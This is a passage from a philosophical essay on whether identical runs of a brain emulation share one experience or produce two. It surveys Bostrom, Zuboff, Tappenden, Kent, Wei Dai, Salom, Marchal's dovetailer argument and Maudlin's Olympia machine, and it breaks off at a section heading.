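Under Unification, there are only ten experiences to sample from, and on either theory, five of them are of reading 2.7 K. The chance of a 2.7 K reading is therefore 0.5 on both theories, so our reading isn't evidence for either and we remain 50% confident. If eight of the ten experiences were of reading 2.7 K and two were of reading 3.1 K, the chance would be 0.8 on both theories, and the reading still wouldn't help. As Bostrom notes, a frequency is useful as evidence only if it depends on which theory is true.

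The problem can also arise in a small universe. In another of Bostrom's examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. If it lands heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. You are one of the three, and you see in a mirror that your beard is black. Bostrom argues that you should be two thirds confident of heads. But if the people and rooms are otherwise exactly alike, Unification implies that there is one black-bearded experience and one white-bearded experience however the coin landed. If you reason as though yours were drawn at random from those two, you learn nothing about the coin from the mirror, which seems wrong.

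However, the Self-Sampling Assumption is about observers, while Unification is about experiences. Bostrom's paper on Duplication deliberately leaves the number of persons open. Someone who thinks that many persons can share a single experience could still count the persons, and would get the same 999,990 to 10 as Bostrom. Zuboff couldn't do this, because he recognises only one subject, but he could try to weight each experience according to how many times it occurs. The argument therefore shows that the number of instances has to affect how we weigh evidence, but not quite that each instance has its own experience.

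Counting copies isn't enough in an infinite universe either. Infinitely many people would read 2.7 K and infinitely many would read 3.1 K, so there would be no simple fraction of people who read each value. Bostrom avoids this problem by assuming a very large but finite number of observers. Arntzenius and Dorr (2017), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, develop a framework for reasoning about evidence that also covers infinite populations. A defender of Duplication who believes in an infinite universe needs a framework of this kind.

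The charge of wishful thinking is weaker against this argument than against the ethical ones. A defender of Unification might accept that observations can't distinguish between theories of a vast universe, but our reasons for believing in such a universe come from observations. Bostrom remarks that theories with this consequence would undermine their own support. If so, nobody could consistently use them to explain why our other observations are worthless.

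### What happens in distant galaxies

Bostrom's fourth argument appeals to intuition. He thinks it would be odd if events in galaxies with no causal connection to ours, or events millions of years ago, could affect whether your brain produces experience. Under Unification, he says, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 this evening, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a sequence of states that another brain has already gone through.

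Unification, as Bostrom defines it, says that a single experience has more than one physical basis, so your brain at 10:34 is as much a basis of experience as the distant one. The objection would be a good one against the view that the first brain to enter a state gets the experience and later ones get nothing. Bostrom's description of Unification is accurate only if "producing" an experience means creating something that would not otherwise have existed.

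Unification is still non-local in one respect. Under Duplication, the number of experiences in two regions is the sum of the numbers in each. Under Unification, we must also subtract any experiences the regions share. For Leeds and Oslo, the total is $1+1=2$ under Duplication and $1+1-1=1$ under Unification. This doesn't require a signal between the machines, just as two bookshops needn't be in contact to stock the same novel. Counting experiences this way may be strange, but it's much less strange than a brain that switches on and off because of events in another galaxy.

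### Running the same program again

The physicist Igor Salom tries to prove something closely related to the fourth argument. Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, calls it the repetition theorem. Suppose that the laboratory runs Ada's ten minutes in Leeds on Monday, resets the machine, and runs them again on Tuesday. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Classical, deterministic physics is enough to explain how a brain works and how consciousness arises from it.
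2. An experience happens at the same time as the physical process that gives rise to it. It doesn't depend on what the system does before or after, except through memory. Smashing a brain with a hammer, for example, doesn't change what it experienced five minutes earlier.
3. The second run starts from the same state as the first and has the same inputs, so it carries no trace of the first run.

Salom concludes that the same experience must arise on Tuesday as on Monday, because nothing in Tuesday's run could register that the same run had happened before. The same applies to an identical system elsewhere, such as the machine in Oslo. Salom puts the word "proof" in quotation marks and concedes that the argument isn't as strong as a mathematical proof.

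The theorem gives a good reason to think that Tuesday's run produces experience if Monday's did. But "the same experience arises" could mean that another experience of the same type occurs, or that numerically the same experience occurs again. Zuboff would accept the second reading, so establishing Duplication requires a further argument.

Salom's first objection to Unification is that the original and the copy differ because they are in different places or at different times. This is true, but defenders of Unification deny that it matters. Salom also objects that if someone built a copy of you far away, your consciousness would immediately become linked to both bodies without any physical connection, which conflicts with classical ideas of cause and effect. But two instances of one type don't need a link to share an experience. A harder question for Unification is how exact the copy has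 to be. If the emulated Ada's headache in Oslo were slightly duller, there would be two experiences, and it seems odd that removing such a tiny difference should leave only one.

Salom doesn't believe the first premise, and uses the repetition theorem as a step in a longer argument against it. Salom replaces the computer with a wooden device that runs a simulation by stamping symbols in sand, recording every step. By the theorem, a second run must produce the experience again. Salom then imagines using a different device for the second run, which only copies the symbols from the first run's record. The sand moves in the same way, so Salom argues that the copying must produce the experience too. But copying the symbols amounts to writing out a very long number, and Salom thinks it absurd that this could be as good as a brain at producing experience.

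One can accept the repetition theorem without following Salom this far. If someone altered a symbol that the copying device had just stamped, the device would still stamp the same next line, whereas in a real computation the change would affect what followed. Kanai and Ma require a simulation to respond to interventions as the original would, so the device fails their test. On their account, a fresh run of Ada's program on Tuesday might produce a headache, but a playback of Monday's recording would not.

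## The view that identical runs share one experience

Zuboff argues for Unification with a thought experiment in which two matching brains gradually exchange their parts. He concludes that the two brains had only one subject all along, and eventually that there is only one subject anywhere.

### Exchanging two brains piece by piece

Imagine that a mad scientist has taken out your brain and put it on the left side of an operating table, with an exact duplicate on the right. Electrodes feed both brains the signals that yours would have received in your head, so it seems to you that you are still sitting and reading. Most people would say that there are two subjects with matching experiences, and that you are the one on the left. Zuboff asks where you would be after the following procedure:

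1. The scientist swaps a quarter of the left brain for the corresponding quarter of the right brain, so quickly that the activity in both continues as before.
2. You have not gone over to the right with a quarter of your tissue, nor have you become a quarter of somebody else. You are still wholly on the left.
3. The second, third and fourth swaps are just like the first, so they don't move you either.
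4. All the tissue that began on the left is now on the right, and the reverse. If the scientist had simply picked up the two brains and switched them, the result would have looked exactly the same, but we would have said that you were now on the right.
5. The two procedures differ only in their history, which seems too slight a difference to settle which side you are on.
6. So nothing ever made you the subject on one side rather than the other. There was one subject with one experience, and it occurred in both brains.

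The same is true of a novel. If we cut two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* down the spine and swap their first halves, half of each copy is replaced, but the novel stays the same. Zuboff has done this in front of audiences.

The fifth step is the weakest, because history often matters to the identity of ordinary things. If a garage gradually swaps all the parts of two identical cars over a year, we could say that each car is still in its own parking space. If the drivers swap spaces instead, the cars have moved, although the parts end up in the same arrangement. Zuboff accepts that we can give similarly loose answers about brains, and say that half of the original is on each side. He thinks we can't say this about a subject, because an experience is either wholly yours or not yours at all. His argument therefore depends on this all-or-nothing premise at least as much as on the swaps. Someone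 who agrees with Parfit could reply that there is no deep fact about which side you end up on, just as there isn't with the cars.

Bostrom replies that the story poses no problem for Duplication. At every moment each brain produces its own stream of experience, and it makes no difference whether we say the brains have changed places or exchanged their matter.

This seems to work as a defence of Duplication. Zuboff never derives a contradiction from there being two streams. A problem arises only when we add that one of them is yours, and Bostrom's thesis isn't about persons. Even if Zuboff were right that there is one subject, he would need a further premise to show that there is one experience, since one person might have two matching experiences at once. But Bostrom's reply is no argument against Unification, because it only describes the case in Duplication's terms. It also won't satisfy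 someone who accepts Duplication and believes that one of the streams is definitely theirs, because they still have to say whether the four swaps moved them.

### From matching brains to all conscious life

Zuboff then supposes that the two brains start to differ. One receives the sensation of a jab in the back, and the other receives the sound of a familiar voice. If you were the single subject in both brains until then, which do you experience next?

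He compares this with patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. When experimenters flashed the word "spoon" to the right half only, a patient would say he had seen nothing, because speech normally depends on the left half, but his left hand could pick out a spoon. A patient who lost either half to a stroke would live on in the other. Zuboff infers that when both halves work separately, the patient is aware of what reaches each half, although each content seems to be all he is experiencing. Likewise, he says, you would feel the jab and hear the voice, but the two contents would not be connected.

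If unconnected contents can belong to a single subject, Zuboff sees no reason why only duplicates should share one. He thinks an experience is mine because it is immediate for whoever is having it, and all experiences are immediate in this way. He concludes that every conscious being is the same subject, a view he calls universalism. This view would rule out retribution, because the criminal and the victim would be the same person.

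One of his arguments is that you would still have existed, completely, if a single atom or memory had been different. On this argument, the same holds after each further small change, and enough small changes can lead to any other conscious being. This argument also relies on the all-or-nothing premise.

Zuboff also makes a statistical argument. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm out of about 200 million reached the egg, and each of your ancestors needed similar luck. Zuboff compares this to waking up in a vast hotel full of drugged sleepers. In the hard game, the organisers wake a sleeper only if 75 coin tosses match a pattern chosen beforehand, while in the easy game they wake everybody. If you wake up, you should conclude that they almost certainly played the easy game. Universalism is like the easy game, because you would have existed whichever sperm had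 reached the egg.

The analogy is doubtful. The sleepers are in the hotel before anyone tosses a coin, so each of them might have slept on, but you did not exist before your conception. Zuboff also admits that universalism changes the reasoning in the hotel. If anyone who woke would be me, my waking is no evidence of which game was played. He would still act as though it had been the easy one, because that policy would probably lead to more experience of being right. It isn't clear that exact duplicates would count as more experience in this sense, so the policy may not solve the problem that Bostrom raised about evidence in a vast universe.

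### One mind with many bodies

People who accept Unification don't have to go as far as Zuboff. In *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, Tappenden (2017) defends a version limited to exact matches, which he calls the unitary interpretation of mind. On this view, exactly similar bodies share one mind, however far apart they are, and that mind divides when a difference reaches it. Tappenden uses the idea to interpret quantum mechanics, but introduces it with the example of an infinite space containing many regions just like ours.

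Tappenden imagines an observer called Hydra, whose body is the set of matching bodies in those regions. When she presses a button, a finger moves in each region because of activity in the brain there. Leibniz had a character call the idea of one person in two distant, similar worlds a "manifest absurdity". Tappenden replies that it seems absurd only if we assume the bodies must be causally connected. In *Against Semantic Externalism and Zombies* (2016), he concedes that the view is counterintuitive but claims that it can meet all the obvious objections.

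Hydra says that the apparatus in front of her weighs one kilogram, but if she is looking at a million matching apparatuses, it seems that it should weigh a million kilograms. Tappenden answers that the object she sees is the set of them, not their sum, and that the set has a definite property only when every member has it. Each apparatus weighs one kilogram, so the set does too. Sets are usually thought to be abstract and weightless, so he borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that an individual thing is identical to the set containing only itself. Tappenden acknowledges that this violates a standard axiom of set theory, but he knows of no argument that it is unintelligible.

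It also means that parts of Hydra's world can be indefinite. Suppose a closed box in front of her holds a duck in some regions and a rabbit in others. Her box then contains neither a definite duck nor a definite rabbit. If she opens it, she divides into one observer who sees a duck and another who sees a rabbit.

*A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Wavefunction* (2023) uses this feature to answer Bostrom, who worries that under Unification you may cause no pain by pricking your finger, because a matching brain elsewhere already has that pain. The paper argues that he overlooks how the shared mind changes what the objects around it are. If your mind spans both places, so do your finger and the needle. The other pricking is then part of what you are doing, so it does not make yours redundant.

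This may help with distant galaxies, but it is less useful to the laboratory. The staff have not been duplicated, and they can see that there are two machines, one in Leeds and one in Oslo. They may ask whether starting the second one would hurt anybody. If identical runs share one experience, it would give the emulated Ada another body without causing another headache, which Bostrom finds hard to believe.

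Tappenden has a more promising response to Bostrom's argument about evidence. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, the villain Dr. Evil is in a base on the Moon when he learns that philosophers on Earth have made two exact duplicates of him and his base. If there are three people who can't tell which they are, he should be two-thirds confident that he'll see Earth when he opens the door. Tappenden thinks there is one person with three bodies, who will divide into someone with one body on the Moon and someone with two on Earth. He argues that this person should also be two-thirds confident of seeing Earth. If he is right, the number of instances can affect what we should expect without adding any experiences.

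### Experiences that repeat but add no value

Kent is concerned with value, and his main proposal doesn't require Unification. He compares emulating the terminally ill Alice $N$ times with emulating $N$ different people once each. If each life has value $V$ and values add up, both projects are worth $NV$, and we should choose the cheaper one. Emulating Alice would probably be cheaper, since the laboratory would have to scan only one brain.

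Kent describes two intuitions against this. Replication inferiority is the view that emulating Alice $N$ times is less valuable than emulating $N$ different people. Replication futility is the stronger view that it is no more valuable than emulating her once, because once Alice's life is part of the universe, repeating it adds nothing, even for her. Replication futility can hold even if the repeats are distinct lives, whereas Unification reaches the same conclusion by holding that there is only one set of experiences to value.

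Kent finds it hard to shake the sense that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He also says he would be glad of an extra year of life as an emulation, but learning that the year would be repeated exactly would add little to his gratitude. He doesn't think the usual reason for diminishing value applies. We enjoy the eleventh orange less than the first because we have had ten, but no Alice remembers the others. Part of the appeal of inferiority might instead be fairness, since it seems unjust to give one person $N$ lives when $N$ people could have had one each.

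These intuitions are about good lives, and they are much harder to accept for Ada's headache, because futility would presumably imply that a billion identical runs of it are no worse than one. Someone who accepts futility for happiness but not for pain probably cares about variety rather than the number of experiences.

Kent also takes the stronger, one-life view seriously. He argues that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, then facts about the physical instances, including how many there are, should make no difference to it. He adds that it is hard to say what a single instance is. We could describe an ordinary computer as several computers running in parallel by imagining each of its wires divided lengthwise, and the same may be true of a brain. This is a problem for anyone who counts experiences by counting instances. But it doesn't show that Leeds and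 Oslo are one instance, because two things can be clearly separate even when others of their kind are hard to count.

### One copy for certain, or a gamble on a hundred

Wei Dai's post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* tests these views with a choice. You learn that you live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in step without affecting one another. The organisation running them is almost out of money. You can have it shut down 99 copies and keep one, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

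On average, one copy survives under either option. The options differ in how the copies' fates are correlated. In a third option, between these two, each copy has an independent 1% chance of surviving, so at least one survives with probability $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.634$. The table gives the value of each option under three assumptions, taking one surviving copy to be worth 1.

| | One copy for certain | Independent chances | All or nothing |
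|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that any survive | 100% | 63.4% | 1% |
| Value if every copy counts in full | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value if only the first copy counts | 1 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Value if $n$ copies are worth $\sqrt{n}$ | 1 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

Wei Dai prefers the certain copy and guesses that most people would too. Unification supports this preference because, on that view, the other 99 copies add no experience. Replication futility also supports it and has the same row in the table. Replication inferiority supports it less strongly, as in the last row.

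One comment on the post suggests that ordinary risk aversion could also explain the preference. But as a reply points out, people avoid risks with money because their first hundred dollars is worth more to them than their last. If risk aversion about copies works the same way, it presupposes that later copies are worth less, which is replication inferiority again. Someone might instead give every copy full value and simply dislike gambling. Offered a choice between one guaranteed copy and two, that person would choose two, whereas believers in Unification or futility would have no reason to, except perhaps as a backup. No choice like this can separate Unification from futility, because the two views differ about what happens, not about what it is worth.

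Self-interest isn't a clear reason to keep one copy for certain either. If you are one particular copy and don't know which, your chance of surviving is 1% whether you keep one or gamble on saving all of them. Keeping one is better for you only if you would live on in whichever copy remained, which assumes an answer to the identity question.

The preference is also weaker evidence for Unification than it looks. One commenter supposes that somebody else is running another 50 copies whose survival is assured. Unification and futility then imply that it makes no difference whether the organisation keeps one copy, gambles, or turns off all 100 and spends the money on a good time. The commenter finds the last option clearly worse. Another commenter suggests that our intuition applies only to copies that are fairly near one another, whereas distance is irrelevant to Unification. Not everybody has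 the intuition, either. One person would choose the gamble because they think it is nobler for all the copies to risk death together than for each to hope the other 99 will die.

### When the telephone rings

If the telephone rings in the Oslo room with five minutes of headache left, Bare Unification implies that there is one experience before the ring and two after it, because the contents of the two runs then differ. It also implies that the laboratory did no harm by starting the second machine but adds five minutes of pain by making a telephone ring, which seems strange.

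The problem is worse when the difference is smaller. Kent imagines a glitch that briefly changes the shade of one pixel in an emulation's visual field, with no lasting effect. If experiences must match exactly to count as one, such a glitch in Oslo would take the number of headaches from one to two and back again. Kent thinks a slight change in lives should change their value only slightly. A defender of Unification could say that the throb is still shared and only the ringing or the altered pixel is extra. But then two strangers whose heads throbbed in exactly the same way would also share a pain, a conclusion closer to Zuboff's view than most defenders would want.

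We could count two runs as separate experiences only when the subject can notice a difference between them. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) applies this to Triana, one subject in three matching rooms, who looks at a sample of grey that is dark in one room, medium in another and light in the third. She can tell dark from light, but not medium from either. She therefore divides into two subjects, one who sees dark and one who sees light, and the brain in the medium room belongs to both. The paper calls this odd but not paradoxical. However, it means giving up the idea that each brain has at most one mind, which is a serious drawback for a view that was supposed to simplify the counting.

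On Tappenden's account, Ada remains one subject after the machines start to differ and divides only when the sound affects her. Until then, her telephone is neither definitely ringing nor definitely silent. Afterwards there are two women, and neither seems to have a better claim to be the earlier Ada. *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Quantum Mechanics* (2023) raises the worry that someone in this position has no reason to expect to observe anything at all. Tappenden responds by adopting the philosopher Ted Sider's view that a person is a momentary stage. Ada *will be* the woman who answers the telephone, and she *will be* the woman who goes on rubbing her temples, but she won't be the pair of them. The drawback is that nobody is strictly the same thing from one moment to the next. Tappenden accepts that, on this view, many people helped write each of his sentences.

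Zuboff avoids the division. He holds that the ringing and the silence are two contents of one experience, and that both are Ada's. But he also thinks there is only one experience in the whole world, so the laboratory can no longer measure how much headache it is causing by counting experiences. He would need another way to measure it.

For someone who accepts replication futility without Unification, the ring need not create an experience, because there may have been two from the start. It gives the second one some value of its own, or in this case some badness. A comment on Wei Dai's post suggests how this could happen gradually. Let $D$ be a measure of how much two minds differ, scaled so that 1 marks the point at which we treat them as fully separate. The second then counts for

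$$M=\min(D,1).$$

$M$ is 0 while the runs are in lockstep and tiny after a glitch, and it rises towards 1 as the woman in Oslo has her conversation. Nobody has a way to calculate $D$, and the formula raises the question of whether two very similar human beings count for less than two different ones. Kent suggests that any sensible measure would put all existing people far enough apart to avoid this, though he is less sure about ants. He also warns against using the idea to devalue groups that somebody dislikes.

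Defenders of duplication have the least to explain at this point. On their view, there were two headaches before the telephone rang and two afterwards, though only one now includes the ringing. Their view leaves open which headache Ada should have expected to have, and Knight bases his case against copying on that question.

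## The view that experience belongs to many computations at once

If the laboratory runs Ada's program only in Leeds, someone who thinks that experience belongs to many computations might mean any of three things:

- (a) The run in Leeds produces no headache by itself. There is a headache only if enough other runs go through the same states.
- (b) The run in Leeds is enough for a headache, but what the emulated Ada should expect to feel next depends on all the runs that share her present state.
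- (c) Each further run gives the headache more weight, whether or not it adds a second headache.

Bostrom accepts the simplest version of (c), since he thinks each run adds a whole headache. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, instead makes an experience's weight depend on how short a program can produce it. The main defender of (b) is Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*. Tappenden holds (b) without counting extra experiences. He says Dr. Evil has one mind but should count his bodies when deciding what to expect.

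None of Bostrom, Zuboff, Kent, Tappenden, Finney and Marchal defends (a), and its consequences explain why. The machines in Leeds and Oslo send nothing to each other. If one run weren't enough, switching on the Oslo machine would start a headache in Leeds without changing anything physical there. If the laboratory postponed the Oslo run for a year, whether anybody in Leeds has a headache today would depend on whether the laboratory carries out the run next year. A defender of (a) could reply that all the necessary runs exist somewhere anyway. But then the run in Leeds always comes with a headache, so (a) is hard to distinguish from (b) in practice.

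### From teleportation to duplication

Marchal begins with three assumptions, which he calls "comp". First, a doctor could replace your brain with a digital device without your noticing any change, provided the device copied your brain in enough detail. Second, every general-purpose digital computer can imitate every other, given enough time and memory. Third, statements of arithmetic, including statements about what a given program does, are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) stresses that he is only working out what follows from the idea that we are machines, not defending it.

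The argument has eight steps, and the first six are about a traveller:

1. A machine in Brussels scans the traveller, destroys her body and sends the description to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds her. Given the assumptions, she survives.
2. The Helsinki machine waits a year before rebuilding her. An observer's diary mentions the delay. The traveller's own diary doesn't, because with no clock or window she can't know about it.
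3. Two machines rebuild her, one in Washington and one in Moscow. Each traveller writes in her diary that she is in one city, and neither writes that she is in both. Before leaving Brussels, she can't predict which city she will find herself in. The two are symmetrical, so she should give each a probability of ½.
4. The Moscow machine waits a year. Delays make no difference from the traveller's point of view, so the probabilities stay the same.
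5. The scanner leaves the original alive in Brussels, while a machine in Amsterdam builds a copy. This is just a duplication in which one of the destinations is Brussels, so she should give each city ½ again.
6. Computers simulate the traveller and her surroundings instead of rebuilding her body. She couldn't tell the difference, at least for a while, so the probabilities still don't change.

Marchal calls the unpredictability at step 3 first-person indeterminacy. The experiment is deterministic, and an outside observer can predict exactly what both diaries will contain, but the traveller can't predict what her own will contain.

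Ada, who survives her scan, is in the situation described in step 5. If the laboratory will run the emulation once, Marchal's reasoning implies that she should assign a probability of one half to finding herself outside the computer afterwards. If it will run two copies in lockstep, the six steps don't settle whether that probability should stay at one half or fall to one third.

The traveller in Brussels knows that one traveller will arrive in Washington and another in Moscow, so it's not obvious what she is uncertain about. Marchal (2008), in *Re: Bostrom Paper*, recalls that Chalmers didn't seem to accept this step when he heard it in a talk. The uncertainty is easier to understand after the journey, when each traveller can wonder from inside a closed box which city is outside. Marchal needs the traveller to have the same uncertainty before she leaves, which is a further claim.

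He also uses frequencies to support the probability of ½. Suppose every traveller returns to Brussels and repeats the journey until each has made it ten times. There will be $2^{10}=1{,}024$ diaries, of which 672 record four, five or six arrivals in Moscow. With more journeys, an even larger proportion of the diaries will record arrivals in Moscow close to half the time. This is a good argument if each diary counts equally, but someone who doubted the probability of ½ could also doubt that the diaries count equally.

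### A program that runs every program

At step 7, Marchal introduces the universal dovetailer, a program that runs all possible programs by switching between them. He had posted a version of the argument to a mailing list a few years earlier as *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* (2000).

The dovetailer takes turns because some programs never stop, so if it tried to finish each program before starting the next, it would get stuck. It can't avoid this by listing only the programs that always finish. Suppose some mechanical procedure could produce a complete list of these, $P_1, P_2, P_3$ and so on. Then we could write a new program that takes a number $n$, finds $P_n$, runs it on $n$ and adds one:

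$$g(n)=P_n(n)+1.$$

This program would also always finish, so it would have to be on the list as some $P_k$. But then $P_k(k)=P_k(k)+1$, which is impossible.

One simple schedule starts a new program in each round and runs one more step of every program already under way:

| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | |
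| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 |

Step $j$ of program $i$ comes in round $i+j-1$, so the dovetailer eventually reaches every step of every program, but extremely slowly. If Ada's program were number 1,000 on the list, its millionth step would come in round 1,000,999, after about 500 billion steps in total. Her program would actually be much further down. If the list is ordered by length, even a 100-bit program has about $2^{100}$ shorter ones ahead of it.

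Marchal asks us to suppose that the universe has enough time and resources for a dovetailer to run forever. The dovetailer will then run Ada's program and infinitely many others that go through the same states, because we can always add useless instructions to a program without changing the computation that matters. Infinitely many more programs will match Ada's ten minutes exactly and then do something different.

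The emulated Ada cannot tell which of these programs is running her. By steps 4 and 6, her expectations do not depend on how long the dovetailer takes or whether her surroundings are simulated. Marchal concludes that what she should expect next depends on all the computations that go through her present state, so in this sense she belongs to infinitely many computations at once. The same goes for us. If you are about to drop a pen, you should expect it to fall only if it falls in most of the computations that continue your present state, by some suitable measure of "most". Marchal infers that the laws of physics must be facts about this measure.

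The dovetailer will produce every experience whatever we do, which seems to make our actions pointless, much as Unification does in Bostrom's infinite universe. Marchal calls Bostrom's use of this point against Unification "wishful thinking". He says that ethics still matters because experiences occur relative to one another, and some continuations are rarer than others. Presumably, if you swing a hammer at somebody's thumb, most of the computations that follow contain pain. That gives you a reason not to swing it, but it's less clear whether it gives the laboratory a reason to leave the Oslo machine off.

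Marchal nevertheless accepts Bostrom's conclusion. He says Duplication can follow from comp if we give weight to whole histories of computation instead of momentary states. In Ada's case, the runs in Leeds and Oslo might count separately even while they are in lockstep, because a telephone will ring in only one of them and they therefore belong to different histories. Ringing the telephone then doesn't create an extra five minutes of headache, though it does under bare Unification. But if the two runs never diverge, we still have to decide whether they are one history or two, and Marchal acknowledges that it is hard to say when computations are equivalent.

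### Maudlin's lazy machine

Someone could escape the conclusion by denying that the universe is big enough to run a dovetailer. Then only the computations that some physical machine carries out would count. Step 8 is meant to rule this out by showing that, given comp, experience can't depend on physical machines. Marchal bases it on an argument he first published in 1988 and on a similar one by the philosopher Tim Maudlin.

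Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that three claims can't all be true:

- Running the right program is sufficient for a given experience.
- Nothing has that experience unless it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
- What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

He starts with a machine called Klara, which runs a program that is supposed to produce, say, a toothache. Klara stores information in a row of water troughs, each of which is either full or empty. Maudlin then constructs a second machine, Olympia, which runs the same program on the same starting data while doing as little as possible:

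1. He rearranges the troughs so that the ones Klara visits during the toothache are next to each other, in the order of the visits. If Klara visits a trough twice, he puts a second trough in the later position and joins the two with a pipe.
2. He replaces Klara with a mechanical arm that moves steadily from left to right, filling and emptying the same troughs as Klara did. The arm does this regardless of what is in the troughs, so it isn't computing anything interesting.
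3. He adds a float to each trough, a chain to each float, and at the other end of each chain a complete copy of Klara. A block of wood jams each copy's gears in the state that Klara would have reached by that point.
4. If any trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move and pull out the block. That copy of Klara would take over, and the arm would stop.

Olympia now responds correctly to every possible set of starting data, so it is running Klara's program. But when it is given the data Maudlin planned for, none of the floats moves and the copies of Klara stay still. The only activity is the arm moving along the troughs, just as it did before he attached anything. If experience depends only on activity, attaching the idle copies can't change what Olympia experiences. But if it depends on the computation, Olympia feels a toothache with the copies attached and nothing without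 them.

Maudlin makes the problem worse with two variations. First, he hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy so that it doesn't touch them. The metal would jam the gears if they started to turn, so Olympia no longer runs the program, although everything that happens is the same. Second, he lets the chains slowly rust. The toothache would have to stop at the moment they become too weak to pull out the blocks, even though nobody has pulled a chain.

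A computationalist could reply that a difference in what *would* happen is itself a difference in physical activity. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never goes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though a differently aimed ball would now go somewhere else. It would be strange to say that removing those pins made the first ball's journey a different physical process.

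The computationalist seems better off giving up the claim that only activity matters. Chalmers's account of functional organization already includes rules for what each component would do in other circumstances, so his view never relied on that claim. Maudlin thinks giving it up has an unacceptable consequence. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods and find the same pattern of firing. Between the two periods, someone has cut a connection that played no part in either. Maudlin says that, on the computationalist's view, the person may have been conscious only the first time. A computationalist can reply that losing one idle connection barely changes the organization of a brain. But cutting *all* the idle connections would change it a great deal, and it isn't obvious that the person would stop having experiences.

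Olympia also may not really run the program in the relevant sense. While the arm is moving, no part of Olympia seems to correspond to a particular neuron, so it arguably fails Kanai and Ma's test of intervening on internal parts. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, reports a different objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. Klein classes Olympia as an "oracle machine", one that looks up answers instead of working them out, and doubts that this kind of computation could support consciousness. These objections weaken the Olympia example, but they don't remove the problem of the idle connections in a brain.

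Even if Maudlin's argument works, it doesn't show that experience can exist without matter. Maudlin gives up the claim that running a particular program is enough for experience. He thinks the program's structure must also come from the active causes in the system, and he leaves open whether a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious. Marchal keeps comp and gives up the idea that experience depends on physical activity. A third option is that experience depends on the whole physical machine, including what its idle parts would do. Step 8 doesn't succeed as long as that option is open.

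### Recordings and missing causes

Marchal's own version, the movie-graph argument, uses a recording. Standish describes an artificial brain made of components in a glass plate, which communicate by sending each other flashes of light. The argument goes like this:

1. The brain has an experience while a camera films all of its activity.
2. Someone cuts some of the connections and projects the film onto the plate, so that the light from the projector sets off each component at the right moment. The pattern of activity is the same as before.
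3. With enough cuts, the plate no longer affects anything, so we can remove it and leave only the film.
4. The light passing through the film now does nothing either, so we can switch it off. We are left with a strip of film moving through a projector.
5. Motion is relative, so we could equally leave the film still and let an observer move past it. Whether there is any experience would then depend on whether someone is walking past a strip of film, which is absurd.

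Marchal takes this to show that physical activity doesn't produce the experience. But a computationalist can object to the second step, for the same reason as with Salom's device for copying symbols. The projector sets off each component whether or not the one before it flashed, so the replay repeats the activity without the causal links that originally produced it. Maudlin makes the same point about a story by Zuboff, in which separate cartridges stimulate the neurons of a scattered brain at the right moments. He says no computationalist would regard the scattered neurons as running the original program.

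Standish has a simple example of the difference between going through the same states and running the same program. One program applies "or" to two stored values, while another applies "and". If both values are true, both programs return "true", but they are different computations because they would have returned different answers if only one value had been true. Standish also points out that the film's contents depend on the original computation. He concludes that the experience belongs to that computation and that a replay doesn't produce it again at a new place and time.

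In *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, a discussion begun by Rudnyi (2017), Marchal says that the movie-graph argument treats a computation as a logical relation that doesn't need anything physical. He compares insisting on matter to believing in an invisible horse that does no work. Matter might be needed for experience, though. It is a truth of arithmetic that Ada's program reaches a certain state after a certain number of steps, and this was true before anyone built a computer, but it doesn't follow that anyone had a headache. To conclude that, Marchal has to assume that arithmetical truths about a computation are enough for experience, just as carrying it out would be, which his opponents deny.

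### Whether other universes can supply the missing runs

Standish thinks that Maudlin's problem disappears if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum process occurs in some branch of the universe. In some branches, Olympia's troughs would therefore hold the wrong amount of water and a copy of Klara would start moving, so the copies would no longer be idle.

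Of these writers' proposals, this reply comes closest to (a). It suggests that a run might have experience only because related runs occur elsewhere. But those runs have different inputs. An identical run in Oslo wouldn't help, because it would keep the same copies of Klara idle. The reply also does little to answer Maudlin's original complaint. He found it incredible that an object with no effect on Olympia could give it a toothache, and a copy of Klara moving in another branch has no more effect on this Olympia than one standing still in the same room.

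In any case, Standish doesn't think the reply saves the ordinary view of matter. He argues that if the many worlds exist, all possible human experiences occur somewhere in them. The many worlds would then play the same role in the argument as a dovetailer, so step 7 would apply without step 8. He concludes that physical and computational accounts of experience conflict in a single small universe, and that in a multiverse the underlying hardware makes no difference to what anyone observes.

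Standish also suggests a way to avoid relying on the many worlds: a computation may be conscious only if it receives inputs from an environment that no program could generate. A program with no inputs would then have no experience. Standish says that dreams aren't counterexamples, because random noise in a sleeping brain supplies the inputs. This requirement would rule out Ada's headache, since her program includes her room and everything in it. It would also rule out the headache in Oslo, so again the number of runs makes no difference. Standish doesn't explain why unpredictable noise should matter so much, and it seems unlikely that replacing a prepared list of random numbers with a live source would cause someone pain.

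### Weighting an experience by the length of its description

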